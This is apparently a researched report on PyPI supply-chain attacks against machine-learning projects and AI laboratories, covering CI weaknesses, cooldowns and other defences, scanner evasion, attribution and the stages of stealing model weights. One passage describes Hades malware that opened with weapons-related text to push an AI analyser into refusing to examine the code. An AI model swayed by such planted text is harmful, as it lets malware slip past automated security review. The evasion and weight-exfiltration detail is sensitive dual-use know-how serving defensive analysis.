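A researcher who doesn't pin package versions is safe as long as nobody hijacks a package in the dependency tree, and the risk of a hijack depends partly on how maintainers publish releases. Between 9 and 11 May 2026, Nesbitt scanned the CI workflows of Python projects with zizmor, a tool by Woodruff that looks for insecure settings.

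About 387,000 PyPI packages named a GitHub repository. They pointed to 343,000 separate repositories, of which 152,000 had workflows. The scan did not cover the packages that named no GitHub repository, which were more than half of PyPI, and it did not separate machine-learning projects from the rest.

Of the roughly 56,000 repositories that used the standard publishing action, 22% had adopted trusted publishing, which left about 44,000 with a stored token. These included some of the most widely used Python packages, such as `fsspec`, a library for reading files from different kinds of storage, which had 616 million downloads a month.

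The scan also flagged these weaknesses:

- About 102,000 repositories had at least one workflow that did not limit its own permissions.
- About 86,000 used somebody else's action without pinning it to a fixed version of the code. This was 91% of the repositories that used any such action.
- About 15,000 let a privileged job restore a cache that a less privileged job could write to.
- About 7,000 used a trigger that can give a stranger's pull request access to secrets.

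Both of the last two findings applied to 1,348 repositories. This is the combination that the Ultralytics attacker used to poison the project's cache.

A smaller study, *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025), supports the finding on pinned actions. Only six of its 222 Python workflows (2.7%) pinned any action to a fixed version of its code, compared with 7% of C++ workflows and 16% of Java workflows. The exact Python percentage is uncertain because it rests on so few workflows. Still, this is one case where researchers measured Python projects and others in the same way, and the Python workflows pinned actions less often.

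Nesbitt's counts of weaknesses are upper bounds on how many repositories an attacker could exploit. The tool reads only the workflow files, so it can't detect whether the owners have made tokens read-only in the repository's settings, whether a person must approve access to a secret, or whether branch protection would block a malicious change. A workflow can also contain a risky pattern that no outsider can reach.

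One of his other findings shows how far such a count can fall. It concerns workflows that insert text such as a branch name into a shell script, as at Ultralytics. Nesbitt added one condition after another:

| Condition | Repositories |
|---|---|
| The workflow inserts such text into a script | about 21,000 |
| An outsider can control the text | 1,396 |
| The trigger always gives the workflow access to secrets | 99 |
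| The same job can change the repository and holds a PyPI credential | 10 |

He did not narrow the 1,348 repositories in the same way, so the number an attacker could exploit through the cache may be much smaller.

Even a few exploitable repositories can matter. In April 2026, an account created two days earlier left a comment on the GitHub page of `elementary-data`. One of the project's workflows inserted the comment into a script, which ran the attacker's command. Ten minutes later, a malicious version that stole SSH keys and cloud credentials was on PyPI. Three weeks before the attack, three of zizmor's checks had flagged the workflow line that inserted the comment, according to Nesbitt's data.

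The scan can also miss insecure projects. About 20% of the repository addresses no longer worked, although people could still install the packages. Zizmor misses projects that publish through a shared workflow in another repository. Nesbitt gives `mistralai` as an example and says it had a stored token, which would fit Mistral's evidence of a direct upload.

Maintainers react to attacks, at least for a while. Nesbitt repeatedly scanned the packages that PyPI classes as critical. Between 6 and 28 April, a period that included the `elementary-data` attack, findings of unpinned actions fell from 7,446 to 6,320. By 11 May, after two weeks without comparable news, they had risen to 6,406.

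### The chance of installing a malicious release

Installation habits and exposure windows together determine how likely a person or an organisation is to receive a hijacked release. Suppose that they make *n* fresh, unpinned installations a day, and that a malicious version is available for *w* minutes. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the expected number of installations within the window is *n*·*w*/1440. If the installations happen at random, independent times, the chance that none of them falls within the window is exp(−*n*·*w*/1440). The chance of at least one bad installation is therefore

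P = 1 − exp(−*n*·*w*/1440)

The table applies this to one person who installs once a week, a CI system that starts 24 fresh jobs a day, and an organisation where 500 people each install once a week.

| Exposure window | One installation a week | 24 installations a day | 500 people installing weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 minutes, the reported window for `lightning` | 0.4% | 50% | 88% |
| 152 minutes, as for LiteLLM in March 2026 | 1.5% | 92% | over 99.9% |
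| 12 h 24 min, as for Ultralytics 8.3.41 | 7% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5 days, roughly as for `torchtriton` | 51% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If a malicious version is available for less than an hour, a single researcher who never pins packages has only a small risk of installing it, but a large organisation with the same habits will probably install it somewhere. Automated jobs can raise the risk even for a small team, which is consistent with the requests from GitHub Actions that arrived within two minutes of the malicious Ultralytics release.

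Pinning only some installations reduces the risk by less than the share pinned. If half of the 500 people used lock files, the chance for a 42-minute window would fall from 88% to 65%. If 90% did, it would fall to 19%.

The formula assumes that every installation has the hijacked package in its dependency tree and that the requirements accept the malicious version. Someone who doesn't use LiteLLM is not at risk from a LiteLLM hijack, however often they install other packages.

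The formula also assumes that installs happen at random times. A CI job that runs exactly once an hour has a 70% chance of hitting a 42-minute window, not the 50% the formula gives, because the window covers 42 of the 60 minutes in each hour. People mostly install packages during working hours, so an attacker who publishes then will reach more of them than the formula predicts, and one who publishes at night will reach fewer.

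The formula also assumes that every installation fetches its files directly from the index, with no local cache. If 500 people install from one internal mirror that copies PyPI once a day, their risks are no longer independent. The mirror may miss a malicious file that is on PyPI only briefly, which protects all 500 people, or it may copy the file and expose them all, possibly for longer than PyPI did.

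The 2026 hijacks of `litellm`, `lightning`, `mistralai` and `agent-framework` left malicious versions on PyPI for about nine hours in total, if the 42-minute figure for `lightning` is right. Someone who freshly installed all four packages once a week, without pinning versions, would have had about a 5% chance of getting at least one malicious version during the year.

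## Which defences would have stopped which incidents

Most of the attacks above would have failed against users who installed only packages matching a complete list of hashes made before the attack, or who refused any release less than a week old. Neither defence protects against a lookalike package that stays on PyPI for months, and neither limits the damage once malware has run.

The table compares four defences that people can apply when they install packages. It assumes that each was in place before the attack, and that the owner of the approved mirror accepts no version less than a week old.

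| Incident | Hash-pinned list | Seven-day cooldown | Approved mirror | Attestation check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `torchtriton`, 2022 | yes | yes, but it also holds back new nightlies | yes | no |
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | yes | yes | yes | probably not |
| LiteLLM on PyPI, October 2026 | yes | yes | yes | no |
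| `lightning` | yes | yes | yes | probably not |
| `mistralai` | yes | yes | yes | probably |
| `agent-framework` | yes | yes | yes | unknown |
| Fake DeepSeek clients | no | yes | yes | no |
| `gptplus` and `claudeai-eng` | no | no | depends on the reviewer | no |
| DevGating packages, 2026 | no | no | depends on the reviewer | no |

### Hash lists, mirrors and attestation checks

A hash-pinned dependency list made before a hijack keeps the malicious release out. PyPI recommends such lists, in the form of lock files, to application developers. The risk returns whenever the owner updates the list.

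Updates are much rarer than installations, though. If 500 people each make one unpinned installation a week, the exposure formula in the previous section gives an 88% chance that at least one of them installs during a 42-minute window. If they all install from one list of pinned versions that a colleague updates once a month, the chance falls to about 0.1%, but a bad update would reach all 500.

An approved mirror is a package index inside an organisation that holds only the packages and versions somebody has accepted. By contrast, a mirror that copies PyPI automatically may copy the malware too. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder recommended an approved mirror in comments to Help Net Security after the `agent-framework` hijack. It also stops most attacks that rely on misspelled package names, because those names aren't on the mirror.

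Dependency confusion remains possible unless the mirror replaces PyPI in the installer's settings. The mirror's owner also has to delete bad files from it, because PyPI can remove only its own copy. The main drawback is the work of reviewing each new package and its dependencies. A researcher who wants a tool today may be tempted to go around the mirror.

An attestation check that kept a record of each project's earlier releases would have caught the direct uploads to `ultralytics`, and probably the one to `mistralai`, whose maintainers normally used trusted publishing. LiteLLM in March and Lightning in April published with stored tokens, so a missing attestation would probably not have stood out.

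The check also fails when the attacker uses the project's own pipeline, as in the TanStack attack. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes another case, in which a malicious npm release had valid provenance, npm's equivalent of an attestation. The release carried a worm that could republish itself on npm, RubyGems and PyPI.

### How a cooldown works

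In November 2025, Woodruff argued that everyone should use cooldowns, which make an installer ignore recent uploads. The reasoning, as Willison (2025) summarises it, is that people usually spot a hijacked release within hours, so a user who waits will rarely install one. In *package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026), a survey of support for the feature, Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation gives another reason, which is to slow automated attacks enough for people to intervene.

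According to Willison (2026), uv has accepted a relative age, such as seven days, since version 0.9.17 in December 2025. pip 26.0 accepted only a fixed date in January 2026, and pip 26.1 added relative ages in April. PyPI advises people to put the rule in the settings for the whole machine, so that it applies to every installation. A seven-day cooldown looks like this:

```
# uv.toml
exclude-newer = "P7D"

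# pip.conf
[install]
uploaded-prior-to = P7D
```

A seven-day age limit is longer than the exposure window of every hijacked release described above and the roughly five days that `torchtriton` was available. The three-day limit in PyPI's example would also have covered the hijacks, but not `torchtriton`, which would have passed the limit on 28 December, two days before PyTorch discovered the malicious package.

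A cooldown is much weaker against lookalike packages. Some disappear within minutes, but `gptplus` was on PyPI for about a year. A cooldown in pip or uv also has no effect on container images, so it would not have helped a team that restarted its LiteLLM gateway from the `latest` image in October 2026.

### Objections to cooldowns, and the replies

A cooldown delays all new releases, including security fixes. PyPI recommends combining it with a scanner for known vulnerabilities. Dependabot and Renovate, two services that propose dependency updates, skip the cooldown for security updates by default. A user can also set the waiting period to zero for one installation. The delay may matter less than it seems, because even the more active language-model projects that Liu and colleagues studied often took longer than a week to install a fix.

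Skipping the cooldown to get a fix has its own risk. Anyone who did so for Ultralytics 8.3.42, the supposed fix, would have installed the miner again.

Nightly builds conflict with cooldowns more directly, because people install them to get recent code. A researcher who needs a feature added a few weeks ago can install a week-old nightly, provided PyTorch's index still has it and lists its upload time. uv also lets users set a different age limit for individual packages.

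If a nightly PyTorch build requires an equally new `torchtriton`, the user must exempt both names. An exemption by name alone would also let in a stranger's new `torchtriton` from PyPI, so the user would still depend on uv's first-index rule to keep it out.

A harder objection to answer is that cooldowns rely on other people finding the malware first. Paterson argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that those who wait use everyone else as unpaid testers. If everybody waited, there would be no infections to report during the first week.

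The incidents only partly support this objection. Victims discovered the Ultralytics miner and the March LiteLLM malware, so universal cooldowns might have delayed both discoveries. But security companies caught the October LiteLLM release, the fake DeepSeek clients and the `agent-framework` hijack. Scanners can examine a new release even if nobody has installed it, and Paterson agrees that they are improving and would benefit from more time.

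He also points out that people can easily bypass a cooldown by accident. If the rule is only in a project's settings, it doesn't apply when someone runs `pip install litellm` outside the project. Machine-wide settings solve this on a laptop, but a newly rented cloud machine or CI job won't have them unless somebody adds them to its image. OpenAI had not yet applied its cooldown to the two devices infected through TanStack.

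Paterson would rather have PyPI hold every new release in an upload queue before publishing it. Debian, a Linux distribution, already makes packages wait two to ten days before they enter its testing version. While a release was in PyPI's queue, scanners could examine the file and PyPI could notify the project's maintainers. Notification would have helped at Lightning and Mistral AI, where the malicious versions matched no release the projects had made. It would have helped less at LiteLLM in October, when the attacker controlled three engineers' GitHub accounts.

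A queue would protect people who have never heard of cooldowns, but would delay every urgent fix unless PyPI had staff to approve exceptions. Paterson suggests charging companies for faster reviews.

In *on dependency cooldowns*, insanitybit (2025) accepts that cooldowns are easy but doubts that they solve the problem. The doubt is justified for malware that nobody can detect during the wait. For example, an attacker who knows that many users wait seven days could write a payload that stays inactive for eight days.

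### Defences at the publisher, the index and the network

The next table covers defences that don't depend on the user rejecting the file. Trusted publishing here includes a human approver and assumes the project has revoked its old tokens. An outbound allow-list is a firewall rule that allows connections only to approved addresses.

| Incident | Would trusted publishing with an approver have stopped it? | How long until the malicious release was gone from PyPI? | Would an outbound allow-list have blocked it? | Would hour-long credentials have limited the theft? |
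|---|---|---|---|---|
| `torchtriton` | no | about 5 days | only if it covered DNS | yes |
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | probably the first, not the second | 12 h 24 min, then 1 h | yes | not relevant to a miner |
| Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | yes | about 8 h 30 min | yes | yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | probably | 2 h 32 min | yes | partly, because the malware kept running |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | no | about 1 h 40 min | unclear | partly, because the malware requested new credentials |
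| `lightning` | yes, if the attacker used a stolen token | within hours | unclear | mostly |
| `mistralai` | no, if the attacker used a maintainer's login | 3 to 4 h | yes | mostly |
| `agent-framework` | unknown | 31 min, then about 8 min | yes | partly, because the malware requested new tokens |
| DevGating | no | some still available on 2 December | yes, for the code it downloads | partly, because the startup hook remains |

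### Requiring a person to approve each release

GitHub lets a project place its publishing job in a protected environment, where the job waits until a named person approves it. The maintainer must also tell PyPI to accept releases only from that environment.

An approver can confirm that a release is intended, but not that the finished file is clean. At Ultralytics, requiring the chief executive's approval would probably have stopped version 8.3.41, which the attacker triggered through a bot account. But the chief executive started 8.3.42 himself, unaware that the cache was still poisoned, and would presumably have approved it.

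The defence also depends on who controls the approvers' accounts, as the October attack on LiteLLM showed. PyPI recommends two-factor authentication on every account connected with a project, including code hosting and email, and says that hardware keys resist phishing. These measures would make it harder for an attacker to log in as an engineer, but would not stop one who had already copied an access token.

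### Scanning and PyPI quarantine

PyPI receives about 700 to 800 new projects a day, plus new versions of existing ones. Outside researchers scan many of these uploads and report malware through a special channel. PyPI automatically quarantines a project after enough reports from trusted researchers.

This system quarantined `telnyx` on 27 March 2026, 1 hour 57 minutes after the first report. The LiteLLM quarantine three days earlier took 1 hour 12 minutes from the first report, so automation was not faster in these two cases. It may still have helped, because the `telnyx` upload came at about 04:00 UTC, when few people in Europe or America would have been at work.

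PyPI could block malicious releases sooner if it could trust a scanner to do so automatically, but false alarms make that difficult. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on features of the code, such as calls that open network connections or run commands. They measured its false alarms on 91,949 releases uploaded to PyPI over 37 days in spring 2025, including 216 known to be malicious.

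They could make the classifier more or less sensitive. The table compares its results with those of two other recent detectors, MalGuard and PyGuard.

| Detector and data | Malware found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Montaruli and colleagues, strictest of three settings, live uploads | 92 of 216 (43%) | 81 |
| The same, middle setting | 180 of 216 (83%) | 781 |
| The same, most sensitive of three settings | 196 of 216 (91%) | 9,152 |
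| MalGuard, test set drawn from 9,664 malicious and 10,000 harmless packages | 98.4% | 0.4% of alerts |
| MalGuard, 64,348 live uploads | 113, share unknown | 31 of 144 alerts |
| PyGuard, test set of 4,757 packages, about half malicious | about 99% | 2 |

At the middle setting, the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.85% of harmless releases, yet fewer than one alert in five was correct. The reason is that malware is rare. If *m* is the share of releases that are malicious, *d* the share of malware the detector finds and *f* the share of harmless releases it flags, then the share of alerts that are correct is

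*dm* / (*dm* + *f*(1 − *m*))

With *d* = 83.3% and *f* = 0.85%, 99% of flagged packages are malicious when half of all packages in the sample are, as in a typical test set. On PyPI, where *m* was about 0.24%, the figure is 19%. High scores on balanced test sets are therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms to expect on PyPI.

PyPI tried malware scanning in 2020 and stopped two years later because of false alarms. Its maintainers told researchers that they could spend about 20 minutes a week checking alerts, at roughly a minute each. The middle setting would produce about 148 false alarms a week, or two and a half hours of work. The strictest setting would produce about 15, which Montaruli and colleagues consider within the maintainers' limit. But maintainers would have to check the true alarms too, since they can't tell which are false in advance, and that would bring the total to about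 33 minutes a week.

Older tools have much higher false-alarm rates. Guo and colleagues, who developed PyGuard, put these rates at 15% to 30% and cite a figure of more than 4,000 false alerts a week, which would take about 67 hours to review at a minute each.

*MALGUARD* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that looks at how central risky function calls are to a package's code. It did better on live uploads, where about 78% of its alerts were correct. Most of the false alerts concerned packages that users had uploaded as tests. But the researchers reviewed only the packages it flagged, so nobody knows how much malware it missed. They also showed that detectors miss more malware as they get older. One standard model trained on packages from 2021 and 2022 found 80% of the malware from those years but only 53% of the malware from 2024.

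Montaruli and colleagues' detection rates are probably too high as well, because undiscovered malware counts as harmless in their data. In a second trial, they scanned 1,596 releases of packages used by a large software company. At a sensitive setting, the classifier raised 46 false alarms in 37 days. A security team could check that many, but none of those packages was attacked during the trial, so it did not test whether the classifier would catch a hijack.

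### How attackers hide from scanners

Attackers already hide code in places that simple scanners don't check. The Hacker News' *Fake Python Spellchecker Packages on PyPI Delivered Hidden Remote Access Trojan* (2026) describes an attacker who put malware in a Basque dictionary file. The first three versions contained the malware but never ran it. The attacker added the trigger in `spellcheckpy` 1.2.0 on 21 January 2026.

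The Hades campaign, a variant of the worm behind the TanStack attack, infected genuine bioinformatics packages and added lookalikes such as `langchain-core-mcp`. According to SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud ‘Hades’ variant affects 23 PyPI package versions*, some versions hid the malicious code in a compiled file, where a scan of the Python source would miss it. The malware also began with text asking for help with biological and nuclear weapons, apparently to make an AI model refuse to analyse the rest. Socket noted that ordinary pattern-matching rules still worked.

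DevGating, which the security company Island reported on 2 December 2026, defeats a different kind of test. Many scanners install or import a package on an isolated machine and watch what it does. The DevGating malware stays encrypted unless the program has already loaded another library. The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) explains how the latest pair of packages worked:

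1. `mailreader` offered a working mail parser and contained a supposed configuration file, which was really a Pickle file holding the encrypted malware.
2. `confext`, published from a different account, contained the code that opened this file.
3. When a program imported the packages, the code checked whether the library `requests` was already loaded.
4. If it was, the code derived the decryption key from the name of a module loaded along with `requests`, then ran the malware.

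A scanner that imports `mailreader` by itself has not loaded `requests`, so the malware stays encrypted and the scanner finds nothing suspicious. A real project often loads `requests` first. The attack is also split between two packages, so neither contains all of it, and if PyPI removes one, the attacker can pair the other with a replacement.

Detectors such as MalGuard analyse code without running it, so they don't depend on malicious behaviour appearing during a test run. But they would still have to connect two packages from different accounts and examine a Pickle file. Nobody seems to have tested them on these packages.

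The campaign began on 25 September and had used eight packages in four waves. By mid-November, none had more than a few hundred downloads, and Island did not know whether the malware had run on any victim's machine. The latest version downloaded only a harmless placeholder, but an earlier wave installed a program for controlling the victim's computer remotely. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the packages were still on PyPI on 2 December. Island had reported the remaining ones only the day before, so this is weak evidence of how fast PyPI responds.

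Island recommends testing packages with common libraries already loaded. That would defeat this version, but an attacker could choose a less common library as the key. The technique would be more dangerous in a hijacked release of a popular package, which could infect many users before a scanner triggered the malicious code.

### Limiting what the malware can reach

If malware does run, an outbound allow-list can stop it from fetching more code or sending out what it finds. Upwind's *durabletask malware* describes a hijacked Microsoft package that contained only a small downloader, which fetched the credential stealer from the attacker's server on import. Blocking that connection would have prevented the stealer from being downloaded.

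The rule must cover all outbound traffic, since a filter for web traffic alone would have missed the `torchtriton` malware's DNS queries. Attacks that send data through services developers need are a bigger problem. Hades sent stolen data to GitHub repositories, and the malicious Trivy release could do the same. A laboratory can hardly block GitHub on machines where people write code, but it can restrict training machines and build jobs more tightly because they need fewer sites.

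Paulsen also advises teams to delete build machines after each job and to use credentials that expire within an hour. With that limit, credentials stolen at the start of the October LiteLLM attack would have expired before Wiz saw the attacker testing Amazon logins. Akamai's *The Telnyx SDK on PyPI Compromise* (2026) reports that the attackers altered Trivy with a token they had stolen three weeks earlier.

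Credential expiry does not help while the malware is still running, because the malware can steal or request the next credential, as it tried to do in both `agent-framework` releases. A laboratory can limit what the malware can reach by giving each machine access only to the data and services its job needs. Keys for commercial AI models and Hugging Face tokens often last much longer than an hour, so they need separate limits.

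### Why removing the package is not recovery

PyPI's quarantine of a release stops new downloads but doesn't affect machines that already have it. Uninstalling the package may not remove the malware either. The DevGating malware created its own startup hook, which kept running after the user removed the packages, and the March LiteLLM malware installed a background service.

Replacing passwords is also not enough, because tokens already issued stay valid. An attacker might have used a stolen credential to create another account or key. And if the owner replaces credentials on a machine that is still infected, the malware can steal the new ones.

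The order of the steps therefore matters:

1. Disconnect the machine before running Python or pip on it, since either could trigger a startup hook.
2. From a clean machine, revoke every credential that the infected one could reach.
3. Review the roles and trusted identities that can issue new tokens, and look for accounts, keys or workflows that the attacker may have added.
4. Rebuild the machine from a clean image, using package versions from before the attack, and delete the malicious file from caches and internal mirrors.
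5. Check whether anyone has published packages or changed repositories with the stolen credentials.

The attackers hijacked `telnyx` with a stolen PyPI token that still worked. Endor Labs, quoted in Help Net Security's *TeamPCP strikes again* (2026), thinks they found the token among data stolen through LiteLLM three days earlier, while PyPI attributes the exposure to Trivy. In either case, the token had been stolen days before the hijack, and the maintainers may not have known they needed to revoke it.

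Revoking stolen credentials can remain urgent long after the malware is gone. Akamai reports that the ransomware group Vect announced a partnership with TeamPCP after the March attacks. If the two groups share credentials, a victim could face extortion from people who had no part in the original theft.

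## Whether a state could reach an AI laboratory through packages

Nobody appears to have publicly tied any of the attacks on machine-learning packages described above to a state. But in March 2026, a group that Google links to North Korea hijacked `axios`, a JavaScript library, and the malicious release ran in a workflow that OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications. A state-linked group has therefore run code inside a leading AI laboratory through a package, though probably without targeting it specifically. Stealing a model's weights would have taken several more steps.

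### Attribution of the machine-learning attacks

| Attack | Suspected attacker | Main public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| `torchtriton`, 2022 | an unnamed person who claimed to be a researcher | the person's own statements |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | unknown | GitHub accounts and a connection from Hong Kong |
| LiteLLM and `telnyx`, March 2026 | TeamPCP | a shared encryption key |
| `lightning`, April 2026 | not established | conduct on GitHub like that of the LiteLLM attackers |
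| `mistralai`, May 2026 | TeamPCP | part of the same worm campaign as TanStack |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | not established | none that identifies a person or group |
| `agent-framework`, November 2026 | unknown | GitHub's advisory named no campaign |

The case against TeamPCP is the strongest. *How a Security Scanner Took Down the AI Supply Chain*, a report by the security company Dream, says the malware in the Trivy, Checkmarx and LiteLLM attacks used the same encryption key and the same method of staying on infected machines. As in the `telnyx` case, the key links the attacks to one another but does not reveal who held the matching private key.

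A Google researcher infiltrated TeamPCP under a false identity, according to 24tv.ua's *Таємний агент Google викрив масштабну хакерську мережу, проникнувши у їхні ряди*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Ars Technica. The researcher befriended a hacker whom TeamPCP later invited to join. This got the researcher into a private chat with about 12 core members, and the researcher found a server full of stolen credentials. Google sent hundreds of warnings to cloud providers so they could cancel the credentials. In April, another criminal group fell out with TeamPCP over money and gave its chat logs to the police.

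Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, on 26 August 2026. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged after months of software supply-chain* (Otto, 2026) reports that they face 14 charges between them and that private researchers had traced one of them through leaked passwords and a ten-year-old gaming profile. Police say the campaign hit more than 1,000 organisations and stole over 500,000 credentials, according to *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (Help Net Security, 2026). These are allegations, and the police have not ruled out further arrests. The later attacks on LiteLLM and `agent-framework` came after the two men were in custody or at least charged, so other people can evidently do the same.

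### What TeamPCP's conduct suggests

TeamPCP behaved like a criminal group. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) describes it as a data-extortion group that pressed its victims for money, and Dream says it worked with the extortion group LAPSUS$. One of the two men arrested is charged with handling the proceeds of crime worth at least $100,000.

Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido, quoted by Help Net Security, found the group hard to classify but did not consider it a state actor. He thought it was unsophisticated, and that it was dangerous mainly because it quickly used techniques that others had published.

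Some of the technical clues were misleading. The two men whom police arrested live in Western Australia, but the clues might suggest a Russian-speaking group with a political motive. The malware in `mistralai` avoided systems set to Russian, and a server used in the March campaign distributed a script that wiped Iranian machines. An attacker can copy a language check from older malware or add one to mislead investigators.

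Similar code can also lead people to blame the wrong group. News reports often credited TeamPCP with the original Shai-Hulud worm of September 2025, which infected more than 180 npm packages. Eriksen says there is no sign that TeamPCP wrote it. He thinks the group cloned the worm and that the original creators remain unknown.

A financial motive does not rule out a state, since North Korea's government hackers also steal money. Whatever TeamPCP intended, it collected credentials that a state could have used. An intelligence service could have bought them from a member or got into the chat, as Google did. There is no public evidence that either happened.

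### North Korean packages on PyPI

The clearest record of a state using PyPI concerns Lazarus, a hacking group that works for North Korea. In February 2024, JPCERT/CC, Japan's computer emergency response team, attributed four packages to the group in *New Malicious PyPI Packages used by Lazarus*. Two of them, `pycryptoenv` and `pycryptoconf`, had names resembling `pycrypto`, an encryption library. The others were `quasarlib` and `swapmempool`.

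Each package contained an encoded Windows program disguised as a Python test file, and a function to decode and start it. Nothing in `pycryptoenv` called that function, so installing or importing the package would not have run the malware. If someone called the function, the program unpacked further files in stages and loaded a tool called Comebacker into memory. Comebacker contacted the attackers' server, which could send it any other Windows program to run.

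JPCERT/CC suggested that the attackers were counting on typing errors. Mistyping a package name would not by itself have harmed the victim, so JPCERT/CC also suspected that the attackers ran a separate script on the target's machine. A fake job test would be one way to get such a script run. TechRadar's *Software developers targeted by malware hidden in Python packages* describes a campaign in which Lazarus targeted Python developers who used Macs with fake job advertisements and tricked applicants into running malicious packages during the hiring process.

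JPCERT/CC based its attribution on the malware. Lazarus had used Comebacker in a campaign against security researchers that Google reported in January 2021, and the new samples shared an unusual pattern of filler instructions with another Lazarus tool. This is reasonable evidence, though weaker than a link to a person or a payment. The earlier campaign also shows that North Korea has targeted technical specialists because of their work, as a state interested in AI might.

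JPCERT/CC counted roughly 300 to 1,200 downloads per package, and The Hacker News (2024) reported a total of 3,269 for all four. As with other lookalike packages, many of these downloads may have come from scanners and mirrors.

SecuriTricks' *Exposing Attack Operations Utilizing PyPI Against Windows, Linux and macOS Platforms* (2024) summarises a July 2024 report on another Lazarus campaign on PyPI, which used malware for all three systems. The Linux malware matters here because most large models are trained on Linux machines. But none of the four package names in JPCERT/CC's report suggests an interest in machine learning.

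### The axios hijack and OpenAI's signing workflow

The `axios` library is on npm, not PyPI. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026) report in Google's *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* that the attackers took over a maintainer's account and changed its email address to one they controlled. They then published two versions of `axios` that required a new, malicious dependency. The two affected release lines normally have more than 100 million and 83 million downloads a week. The exposure window ran from 00:21 to 03:20 UTC on 31 March 2026.

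npm ran the dependency's code during installation. The code identified the operating system and downloaded a matching backdoor, then tried to delete itself and restore the original package file so that nobody would notice the change. The backdoor contacted the attackers every 60 seconds for instructions. They could use it to list files or run programs of their choice.

This design suits espionage better than the malware in most of the Python hijacks, which quickly steals whatever it can find, because an operator can see which machines have connected and spend time only on the interesting ones. There is no sign that the operators in this case did so at an AI company.

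Google attributes the hijack to UNC1069, a group it describes as linked to North Korea and motivated by money. Larsen and colleagues give three main reasons:

- The backdoor is a newer version of one that Google had already attributed to the group. Both versions store programs in the same temporary folders and identify themselves to their server with the same uncommon text.
- The attackers' server had connections from a VPN address that the group had used before.
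- Neighbouring servers had a history of use in the group's operations.

Each clue could have an innocent explanation, such as stolen code or a shared VPN, but it is less likely that all of them do. CrowdStrike also linked the hijack to North Korea, with moderate confidence and under its own name for the group, according to VPN Central's *North Korea-linked hackers likely used the Axios npm compromise*. The two companies may have looked at much of the same data. Neither finding establishes that the North Korean government ordered this attack.

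OpenAI did not name the attackers when it disclosed its own exposure on 10 April. *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026), from the news site Axios, which is unrelated to the library, connects the incident to Google's finding. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), a GitHub Actions workflow downloaded and ran the malicious version of the library. The workflow had access to the certificate OpenAI uses to sign Mac applications such as ChatGPT Desktop and Codex.

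OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not obtained the certificate, partly because of the order in which the job ran the package and loaded the certificate. It replaced the certificate anyway. It also said it had found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data or intellectual property. An outside investigator helped OpenAI, but only OpenAI's own summary is public.

The certificate would have helped an attacker to reach OpenAI's customers, but it would not have given access to the company's models.

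OpenAI blamed a configuration error. The workflow did not pin the version of the action it used or impose a waiting period on new packages. A one-day wait would have kept out the release, which was available on npm for only three hours.

### Patience in the XZ Utils backdoor

An attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems, nearly succeeded in 2024. From 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project useful improvements, while other accounts pressed its overworked maintainer to accept more help. Jia Tan eventually gained the right to publish releases, and in February and March 2024 released versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, which contained a hidden backdoor.

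On some Linux systems, the XZ Utils backdoor let the holder of a particular private key run commands through the remote login service. Nobody else could use it, so it caused none of the visible damage that exposed the Ultralytics miner. Part of the code that activated it was in the release files but not in the public repository. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor on his own initiative after noticing that logins took about half a second too long.

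That was about five weeks after the first malicious release, so a seven-day cooldown would have let it through. Few stable Linux systems had adopted the new versions. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. The years of preparation made many observers suspect a state, but long preparation alone can't prove it. Dream reports that TeamPCP also set up some of its servers months or years before using them.

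### From a researcher's machine to the weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and whoever has them can run the model without its owner's restrictions. An attacker who started with a malicious package would have to get through four stages to steal them.

| Stage | Closest public precedent | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Run code on a laboratory machine | `axios` in OpenAI's workflow | hash lists and cooldowns |
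| Steal a useful credential | credentials from OpenAI's internal code, taken in the TanStack attack | short-lived credentials with narrow permissions |
| Reach the place where the weights are | none known, though LiteLLM malware tried to spread through computing clusters | isolated storage and restricted software interfaces |
| Copy the weights out | none known through a package | limits on outgoing data |

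The third stage is probably the hardest to judge from outside. A researcher's laptop may hold keys for small experiments but not for the company's best model. The attacker would then have to find a colleague or an automated job with more access. Trend Micro describes the March LiteLLM malware as expanding its access in a similar way, from stealing credentials to spreading through a Kubernetes cluster and leaving a backdoor.

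*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, examines how to block the later stages of an attack. It recommends keeping the weights in a few closely monitored systems and letting people use them only through software that makes copying difficult. It also recommends keeping outside code to a minimum in the software that handles the weights, which would reduce the number of packages that could give an attacker direct access to them. Some of the experts RAND consulted wanted to limit access to the low tens of people at most, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or unworkable.

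A forgotten extra copy of a model's weights can defeat other security measures. RAND considers it more than 80% likely that a state operation could exploit a less secure copy at an ordinary technology company.

### How long the copying takes

Frontier models are large files. If a model has *P* parameters stored at *b* bytes each, and the attacker can send *r* bits a second, then copying it takes

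*t* = 8*Pb* / *r* seconds

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 TB. Transferring it at 10 Mbit/s would take about 18.5 days. The table shows how the transfer time varies with the connection. The middle column assumes that the attacker first compresses each parameter to half a byte, which reduces the model's quality somewhat and requires a machine inside the laboratory to do the conversion.

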